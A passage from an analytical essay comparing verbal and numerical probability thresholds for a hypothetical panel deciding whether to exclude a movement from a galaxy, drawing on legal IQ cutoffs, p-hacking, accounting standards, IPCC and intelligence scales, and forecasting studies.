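| Low end of the error range around the lowest score | 69 | Yes |

Alabama suggested several methods, including using the average, the median or the highest score. The federal appeals court at first relied on the low end of the range for the lowest score. When the Supreme Court asked it to explain itself, it replied that it had weighed all the scores together with the expert testimony. The federal district court, which heard new evidence years after the murder trial, had done the same. It called the case close and found Smith disabled after looking at how he functioned in daily life.

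The Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should combine scores, but dismissed the case in May 2026 without ruling. The lower court's decision stands, so Smith can't be executed. The vote to dismiss was five to four, according to PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*. Justice Sotomayor noted that none of the experts who testified in the district court, including Alabama's own, had used any of the state's proposed methods. Justice Alito, dissenting, warned that without guidance a defendant's life would depend on which expert a judge believed.

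The choice of method would have decided this case, since one method gives 69 and the others give 74 or more. The phrase "70 or below" does not indicate which is right. A panel applying a 90% rule to a dozen estimates would have the same problem. Unless its rules already specified how to combine the estimates, each party would argue for the method that suited it.

### Judges who want to reach the line

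Scientists face a similar temptation, because in many fields a result counts as "statistically significant" only if its p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. A researcher who wants to publish can make a p-value below 5% more likely through choices that look innocent, such as which outcome to report, which participants to leave out, and when to stop collecting data. If there is no real effect and the researcher tries five independent analyses, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 5% is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With twenty analyses, it is about 64%.

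Published p-values in several fields cluster just under 5%, with fewer just above it than a smooth distribution would produce. This is partly because some researchers adjust their analyses to get below the threshold. Journals also prefer to publish significant results, which would leave a gap above 5% even if no researcher adjusted their analysis.

Panellists with a favourite result would have even more freedom, because no formula would constrain their estimates. A panellist who loathed a group and thought it 86% likely to deserve exclusion could write 91%. She could also raise her estimate without lying to herself, by choosing how to word the forecast. In the earlier example of a movement that might torture or enslave the people it created, the estimate was 69% if the panel counted only torture and 92% if it counted slavery too. Trying both wordings and keeping the one she liked would be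 like a researcher running five analyses and reporting only the one he liked.

Many scientists now guard against this by registering their analysis before they see the data. A panel could likewise fix the wording of the forecast, and the past movements it would use for comparison, before anybody named a group. Outsiders can also check numerical estimates for signs of manipulation. If twelve panellists each judged twenty value systems, there would be 240 estimates on file, and many 90s and 91s with hardly any 88s or 89s would look suspicious. Under a verbal standard, outsiders couldn't make this check because the file would contain only the verdicts.

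### Redefining a word afterwards

People who state a judgment in words can reinterpret it after the event. Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, tested this in accounting, where people often want to reach a particular conclusion. He predicted that they would give an optimistic assessment in words, such as "somewhat possible", which they could redefine if things turned out badly. The new meaning would be loosely connected to the old one, so they could claim to have meant it all along. He also predicted that verbal assessments would be more biased than numerical ones but seem easier to justify. His experiment supported both predictions.

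A panellist who wants to admit an allied group can write that it is "somewhat possible" that the group will enslave people. If this reassures the panel, and the group is admitted and does enslave people, she can say that the phrase was a warning. Had she written 15%, she could still say that unlikely things happen, but she could not claim to have given a higher probability.

Piercey compared ways of stating an estimate, not a standard. His result therefore supports having panellists record their estimates as numbers, whether the standard is in words or numbers. If a panel adopted a 90% rule but let its members report that a group was "very likely" abhorrent, it would reintroduce the problem.

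Accounting rules also use words as thresholds. American rules require a company to record an uncertain loss, such as one from a lawsuit, if the loss is "probable". *Probable at First Glance, but Unlikely After Closer Look* reports a survey of 569 accountants who put probabilities on "probable", "remote" and similar terms from the international standards. Accountants who tended to reflect before answering were much more reluctant than impulsive ones to record or disclose an item, so the outcome depended partly on the reader's temperament.

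The direction of translation also matters. In *Numeric‐to‐verbal translation of probability expressions in SFAS 5*, accounting students matched each of eleven probabilities to one of the accounting standard's terms. Their answers were fairly consistent, whereas people who translate words into numbers give unstable answers that depend on the context. A panellist deciding how sure "clearly too abhorrent" requires her to be is translating in this less stable direction. However, the students' judgements may differ from those of experienced accountants, and neither group was interpreting terms for a decision about the future of a galaxy.

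A rival could exploit this instability without changing the evidence, by influencing who sits on the panel. Take the nine judges from *Fatico* who put a number on reasonable doubt, and suppose they all agree on an estimate of 82%. Only two of them, with thresholds of 76% and 80%, would then exclude. A panel of three that votes by majority would need both of them to exclude. A randomly drawn panel has a 7 in 84 chance, or about 8%, of including both, but a rival who chooses the panel can guarantee it. Under a stated threshold of 90%, the same three judges would all have to admit the group, so the rival would also need to find judges with inflated estimates.

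Claimants can also manipulate a standard written in words. Under a test such as "akin to Nazism", a movement knows what it must avoid resembling, and it could drop the uniforms and slogans but keep the same plans. It could describe the people it meant to own as being under its care. But it would not know how much it had to change to pass, and that uncertainty might make it more cautious. Accounting researchers have tested whether vague rules have this effect.

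### Whether vague rules make people more careful

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments in which chief financial officers classified a lease under either a precise standard with bright lines or a less precise one that required judgement. Under the less precise standard, the officers were less likely to report aggressively, even though they had more discretion, and they also agreed with one another more.

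The explanation is that a precise standard makes an aggressive choice easier to justify. An executive with a lease at 89% can point to the rule, and nobody can fault him. Under a vague standard, he has to persuade auditors and regulators that his treatment reflects what the lease really is, and he worries that they will disagree. Participants' answers to follow-up questions fitted this. Brattle's *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017) suggests that fear of lawsuits plays a part. A strong audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts, made executives less aggressive under the precise standard but made no difference under the vague one. That also fits if the vague standard had already made them careful.

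Hunter and colleagues review two other experiments with similar results. In one, by Peytcheva, participants had to classify a picture as a duck or a rabbit and earned more for "rabbit". When the picture was fairly clear, it made no difference whether they had rules or principles to follow. When it was ambiguous, fewer of those given principles answered "rabbit". In the other, by Psaros and Trotman, slightly more managers kept a related company out of their accounts when they had rules to apply rather than principles.

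The effect of a precise standard depends on people's incentives. Hunter and colleagues gave a lease case to 135 experienced preparers of accounts, more than half of them chief financial officers, and varied both the standard and the incentives. When the incentives rewarded short-term results, the precise standard led to more flattering accounts, as in the 2011 experiments, but when they rewarded long-term performance, it led to less flattering ones. One reading is that a precise standard lets people do whatever their incentives favour.

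Evidence from real companies is less encouraging for vague rules. *The standard-setters' toolkit* looked at firms in Australia and the United Kingdom, and in one test Canada, as those countries moved to international accounting standards. Neither removing the bright lines nor explicitly requiring companies to follow the principle noticeably increased the number of leases they put on their balance sheets. The experiments measured what an executive does with a lease he is given. In practice, companies also write the leases, and they may have kept writing them with the old percentages in mind.

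### Which weakness is worse

Piercey found that vague language made people more biased, while Agoglia and colleagues found that it made them more careful. These results seem to conflict, but the studies differed in who decided what the words meant. Piercey's participants chose their own phrases and could reinterpret them later. The executives in the other study had to apply somebody else's phrase, and a regulator might interpret it against them. Vague words therefore restrain people who must answer to an independent interpreter, but give leeway to people who interpret the words themselves.

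This is an argument for using words with claimants, who would not control the interpretation. A group unsure where the line lay could not plan to stop at 89%. But the threat that worked on executives is weaker here. An executive who misjudges a vague rule may face a lawsuit that he could have avoided by being honest. A group that would be excluded if it were honest loses nothing more by concealing its aims and getting caught. To deter it, the panel would need to penalise concealment itself, such as by taking back a share after discovering a lie, and somebody would have to be able to enforce this across a galaxy. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, a mathematical model with the same title as the 2011 experiments, also find that principles produce more relevant information but are harder to enforce than rules.

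A verbal standard is easiest to manipulate when judges apply it. Most panellists would have an interest in the result, and no higher court would check how they had interpreted the phrase. With only a few cases, there would be little precedent to constrain them. They could also shift the threshold without noticing, as mock jurors do when they think a punishment is too harsh.

A numerical standard is easiest to manipulate when the people it applies to can calculate their own score. A company's lawyers can calculate that the payments in a draft contract come to 91% of an asset's value, and rewrite the contract to bring them down to 89%. The leaders of a movement can't do that with a panel's estimate. They would know that the threshold was 90% but not whether the panel would put them at 70% or 97%, so they would hide as much as they could, just as they would under a verbal standard. Knowing the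 threshold would help them much more if the panel replaced its judgement with a checklist like the Depravity Standard, because a group that knew that 18 points out of 25 meant exclusion could arrange to score 17.

For a panel that forms its own estimates, flexible wording is probably more dangerous than a precise number, because judges and rivals can exploit it, while a number mainly helps claimants who can measure how far they are from the threshold. Words would be the safer choice if the judges were independent, had nothing to gain, and had to defend their reading to someone who could overrule them. Words would also be safer if claimants could find out their likely scores in advance, for example by submitting draft programmes until one passed. Under either standard, the panel would remain open to forged evidence and well-hidden aims, since these distort the estimate before anyone compares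 it with a threshold.

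## Standards that combine words and numbers

The drafters of an exclusion standard can combine words with a number. They could print the number beside the words, treat it as a guide, add a margin for error, withhold it from the claimants, or use it only for the factual half of the question. Each option removes a weakness of using words or a number alone, but introduces a new one.

### Printing the number beside the words

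The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, assigns probability ranges to seven phrases. "Unlikely" means below 33%, "likely" above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "virtually certain" above 99%. Every report includes the table, but readers do not seem to absorb it. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* cites a 2012 study by Budescu, Por and Broomell in which people still put "very likely" at only 65% to 75%.

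*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues) describes a later survey covering 24 countries. Budescu (2016) told the panel in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that the survey drew almost 11,000 usable answers. In every sample, people took the phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the scientists intended.

Printing the range next to the phrase helped. Readers who had only a link to the table opened it about one time in eight, and their interpretations matched the official range 27% of the time. When the range was printed in the text, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", they matched 40% of the time (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019, *Verbal probabilities*). Budescu adds that printed ranges made the phrases' meanings more consistent across languages, which rivals would need if they had to read an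 exclusion standard in translation.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the scale that American intelligence agencies use. They showed 924 people eight sentences from intelligence reports, such as a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse, and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. People's ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average when they saw only the words, and by 66% when the official range appeared in brackets. Neither a link to the table of official ranges nor a pop-up note made much difference.

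Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this measure penalizes precise answers. Someone who takes "likely", officially 55% to 80%, to mean 60% to 75% scores only 60%. They recalculated the overlap so that such an answer counted as full agreement, and got 51% for words alone, 60% for the table and 82% for the brackets. Agreement was still much higher with the brackets, but even people who had the figures in front of them did not always stay within the range.

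These experiments tested how people read somebody else's estimate, whereas an exclusion standard tells judges what to do. Kagehiro's *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* reviews research on a closer case, mock jurors applying a standard of proof. Their verdicts moved in the intended direction when they received a legal definition together with a percentage, as they did with a percentage alone.

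The drafters should therefore put the number in the question the panel votes on, such as "Are you sure beyond a reasonable doubt (at least 90%) that this group deserves exclusion?" Putting it in an annex or a training course would probably be less effective. Wintle and colleagues note that even weather forecasters, who are trained to match particular phrases to particular numbers, give the same phrases different numbers in different contexts.

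The drawback is that the words and the number can conflict. A panellist who believes that "beyond a reasonable doubt" means 100%, as some American judges do, has to choose whether to follow the words or the number. The rule could state that the number prevails, but then the words would no longer affect the decision.

### Borrowing a ready-made scale

Drafters might prefer to adopt an existing scale. Several organisations have one, but they define the words differently. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, sets out its scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015). The UK government's scale is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three others.

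| Scale | "Likely" | The next term up | What an estimate of 88% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 66–100% | "Very likely", 90–100% | "Likely" |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% | "Very likely", 90–95% | "Likely" |
| NATO | 60–90% | "Highly likely", more than 90% | "Likely" |
| US intelligence | 55–80% | "Very likely", 80–95% | "Very likely" |
| UK intelligence | about 55–75% | "Highly likely", about 80–90% | "Highly likely" |

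A climate scientist and an American intelligence analyst who both thought it 88% probable that a movement would enslave people would use different terms for that probability, and a panel hearing both might conclude that they disagreed. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, so an estimate of 92% has no term. The gaps discourage analysts from arguing over a point or two when they describe a risk, but a rule that has to include or exclude every group cannot have gaps.

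These scales also give each term a range, but a standard needs a single lower limit. If the drafters wrote that a group must be "very likely (80–95%)" to deserve exclusion, each judge could set her threshold anywhere in that range.

### What rounding into words loses

British intelligence analysts use words instead of percentages because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a percentage might look more precise than it is. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested whether the extra precision of percentages is useful. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015, on 380 questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

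The researchers replaced each percentage the forecasters gave with the midpoint of the range that a verbal term would cover, then measured how much less accurate the forecasts became. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, on which lower is better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not.

Rounding forecasts to the seven terms of the current American scale raised the error on a typical question by only 0.9%. Rounding to three levels, such as low, moderate and high confidence, raised it by 7.3%, and rounding to two, which is roughly what a reader gets from "we judge that", raised it by 22.1%. For the best forecasters, the top 2% each year, the increases were 1.7%, 54.7% and 141.7%. The larger percentages partly reflect how small the errors of these "superforecasters" were to begin with, but they still mean that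 vague words lose the most information when the judges are good.

So a panel that reported its estimates in seven well-defined terms would lose little accuracy on average. But a 90% rule could not work with the American scale, because "very likely" covers everything from 80% to 95%, and estimates of 81% and 94% would get the same label.

The study has limits when applied to value systems. The forecasters gave numbers, which the researchers rounded afterwards, so the study did not test forecasts written in words. The average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed, whereas a panel would be predicting what a group would do over thousands of years. If the panel's estimates were little better than guesses, rounding them would lose nothing. The study also did not test the moral claim, which has no outcome to score it against.

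The forecasters could choose any whole percentage, but about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five. Panellists would probably round the same way, and many would write exactly 90%. If the panel counted how many members had reached the threshold, the verdict could then depend on whether the rule required "at least 90%" or "more than 90%". A threshold of 88% or 92% would mostly avoid this problem.

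### One group and nine estimates

Suppose a movement called the Custodians claims a galaxy. Its members believe people are happiest under lifelong guardians. They plan to create people who want to obey, and to give them no way to leave. Under the rule, the group loses its share if the panel estimates at least a 90% chance that it deserves exclusion. Nine panellists read the file and give estimates of 82%, 84%, 86%, 88%, 89%, 91%, 93%, 95% and 97%.

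These figures add up to 805, so the mean is 89.4%, and the median is 89%. The Custodians get their galaxy under either method.

Now suppose the panellist at 82% rereads a founder's speech and raises her estimate to 88%. She still thinks the case falls short of 90%, but the total rises to 811 and the mean to 90.1%, so the panel must exclude the Custodians. The median is still 89%.

| How the panel combines its estimates | First estimates | After one panellist moves from 82% to 88% |
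|---|---|---|
| Mean | 89.4%, included | 90.1%, excluded |
| Mean without the highest and lowest figures | 89.4%, included | 90.0%, excluded |
| Median | 89%, included | 89%, included |

The median looks steadier than the mean here only because of which panellist changed her mind. With nine panellists, the median reaches 90% exactly when at least five of them do, so it gives the same result as a majority vote. If the panellist at 89% had moved up one point instead, the median would have been 90% and the Custodians would have lost their share, whereas the mean would have been 89.6% and they would have kept it.

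Next, suppose the same nine people keep their original estimates but must decide whether the Custodians are too abhorrent "beyond a reasonable doubt". Each must now choose a private threshold for that phrase. If they use the nine thresholds from the *Fatico* poll, which ran from 76% to 95% and were most often 85%, the verdict depends on which panellist has which threshold. If the panellists with the lowest estimates also have the lowest thresholds, all nine vote to exclude. In the arrangement that favours the Custodians most, only four do.

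A majority votes to exclude in about 99% of the possible pairings of estimates with thresholds. With the same nine estimates, the panel narrowly admits the Custodians under a 90% rule but almost always excludes them under the verbal standard, because most of the *Fatico* judges required less than 90%. If exclusion had to be unanimous, the panel would almost always admit them, since all nine vote to exclude in only one pairing in 630.

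The panellist's move from 82% to 88% would also matter less under a verbal standard. She would change her vote only if her private threshold fell between those figures, such as at 85%, and her colleagues would not know why she had changed it.

In both versions, the panellists disagree equally about the Custodians, with estimates from 82% to 97%. Under the verbal standard, they also disagree about how sure they need to be, and the record of the vote does not show this. Stating a number removes that second disagreement, but anyone who wants a particular verdict then has to change the estimates to get it. If the panel averages its estimates, excluding the Custodians takes five more points in total, which the panellists at 95% and 97% could supply by writing 97% and 100%.

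A panellist can also apply a private threshold by misreporting her probability. Suppose the panellist at 82% thinks that 80% ought to be enough. If she writes 90%, the mean rises to 90.3% and she gets the verdict she wanted. Stating a number still helps, because her colleagues can ask her what in the file justifies 90%, whereas they could not have questioned a threshold she never wrote down.

### A number that guides without binding

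A strict numerical cutoff could let half a percentage point settle the fate of a galaxy, which seems harsh. The drafters could instead keep the words as the standard and add that they normally mean at least 90%, so that the panel could depart from the number. The majority in *In re As.H.* used figures this way, citing surveys of judges without adopting any number as the law. Judge Posner opposed going further with juries, writing in his concurrence in *United States v. Hall* that numerical probabilities help in gambling and scientific research but probably would not help jurors deliberate (quoted in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*).

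A guide lets the panel respond to facts the drafters did not foresee. For example, the Custodians might have agreed to let inspectors live in every settlement, which would justify a higher threshold.

The drawback is that the panel has the most freedom in close cases, when the parties have the most reason to pressure it. At 89.4%, the Custodians' enemies could argue that the panel should round up, and at 90.1% their friends could argue for leniency. Both sides would again be arguing about the threshold after they knew whose share was at stake.

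People may also stop using a guide that nobody enforces. ODNI requires American analysts to choose their probability terms from its scale, but an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, says they seldom do and calls the scale "restrictive and cumbersome". In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with printing percentages in two of its main report series, according to an article published by the CIA, and nearly forty years later the agencies were still looking for better ways to express uncertainty.

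A compromise would let the panel spare a group that scored above 90% but never exclude one that scored below. Every group would then know how confident the panel must be, at a minimum, to exclude it. However, the panel would probably spare groups with allies among its members more often than groups without any.

### A margin for error in the estimate

Courts that decide whether a defendant's IQ is 70 or below have to allow for the error in the test. A panel could similarly exclude a group only if its mean estimate exceeded 90% by more than the likely error. One measure of that error is the standard error, which shows roughly how much the mean would vary if the organisers drew a new panel of the same size from the same pool. For the Custodians' first nine estimates, it is 1.7 points, and subtracting it from the mean leaves 87.8%. After one panellist's change from 82% to 88%, the same calculation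 gives 88.7%, which is still below 90%, so the change no longer leads to the Custodians' exclusion.

But a probability already expresses doubt. Friedman and colleagues point out that if a probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, its expected value is the midpoint. A judge who thinks the figure is somewhere between 85% and 95% should therefore act as if it were 90%. If the drafters derived the 90% threshold from how bad each of the two errors would be, adding a margin only raises the threshold, which they could have done by writing a higher number, such as 92%.

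The margin makes better sense as a correction for overconfidence, which practice forecasts about past movements could measure.

A margin also gives a single dissenter more power. Suppose eight panellists estimate 93% and the ninth is a friend of the group. Under the plain mean, the friend has to estimate below 66% to prevent the group's exclusion. If the panel subtracts the standard error from the mean, any estimate below 79.5% is enough, because a low outlier both lowers the mean and raises the standard error.

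Analysts writing British intelligence reports give a probability and a separate confidence rating of high, moderate or low, which depends on the quality of their information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An exclusion standard could likewise require a probability of at least 90% and high confidence. A 95% estimate that rested on two defectors' stories would then not be enough to take away a group's share.

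People easily confuse confidence levels with probabilities, though. ODNI tells analysts not to put the two in the same sentence, and Friedman and colleagues think that many foreign policy analysts treat them as interchangeable. Their example is the American agencies' January 2017 report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence", but the report's key judgements used none of the probability terms defined in its own glossary. A panel that confused them might count thin evidence twice, by lowering both its estimate and its confidence, or overlook it altogether.

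### Withholding the number from claimants

Another combination is to publish the words and tell only the panel the number. Claimants would know that the panel excludes groups that are "clearly too abhorrent", but not that this means 90%. The aim is to stop claimants from adjusting their behaviour to stay just below the threshold. The benefit is probably small, because a movement's leaders cannot calculate their own score.

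Secrecy does more damage to legitimacy. An excluded group could not tell whether the panel had lowered the number to exclude it, and newcomers would be at a disadvantage to the parties that had negotiated the figure. It is also hard to see why people should accept permanent exclusion under a rule they are not allowed to read.

Claimants might also misread a standard stated in words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. Friedman and colleagues recount that the Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Similarly, a harmless but unpopular group might guess that "clearly" meant 60% and go to war instead of submitting to judgement, even though a 90% rule would have protected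 it.

Sealing the number would remove part of the problem. The panel could write down its threshold before the first claim, give sealed copies to several rival groups, and open them after deciding every case. Nobody could change the threshold halfway through, and everyone could check the verdicts afterwards. This works only if all the claims come at once, because anyone who applied later would know the number. A group that lost by a tenth of a point would also have had no chance to argue that the threshold was too low.

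### Separate panels for the facts and the morals

Each of the nine panellists gave a single figure covering two claims, that the Custodians would carry out their plan and that the plan is bad enough to justify exclusion. The figure of 82% might come from someone who doubts that the Custodians would do it, or from someone who doubts that it is wrong to create people who enjoy obeying. One panel could instead forecast the group's conduct and apply the 90% rule to its forecast, while a second panel voted on a question stated in words to decide which kinds of conduct justify exclusion.

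This would let the organisers choose the members of each panel on different grounds. They can measure forecasting skill. In the tournament that Friedman and colleagues analysed, its organisers randomly assigned some people to teams and gave some an hour's training. Trained teams had an average Brier score of 0.136, compared with 0.189 for untrained people working alone. The top forecasters mostly stayed ahead in later years, and they were not necessarily subject experts. Nobody can score moral judgement this way, so the organisers might choose the moral panel for how well it represents the parties.

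If the moral panel ruled on conduct first, without knowing which group was planning it, its members could not favour an ally. Ruling first would also fix the wording of the forecast in advance. The organisers would have to mix some invented conduct in with the real cases, because with only a few dozen claimants the members could otherwise easily guess, for example, who wanted to create obedient people.

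The forecasters would need to know what their number was for, because otherwise they might examine the evidence less carefully. But forecasters who disagreed with the moral panel could then skew their forecasts to undo its decision.

A vote also hides the moral panel's doubts. Suppose the forecasters are 92% sure that the Custodians would carry out their plan, and the moral panel votes eight to one that the plan justifies exclusion. The rule then treats the moral claim as certain. If a fair estimate of that claim would be 95%, and the two claims are independent, the probability that the Custodians deserve exclusion is 0.92 × 0.95, or about 87%, so the panels have excluded them at less than the 90% the rule was meant to guarantee. To keep the overall probability at 90%, the drafters would have to require a forecast of about 95%, but they could not calculate that threshold without a probability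 from the moral panel.
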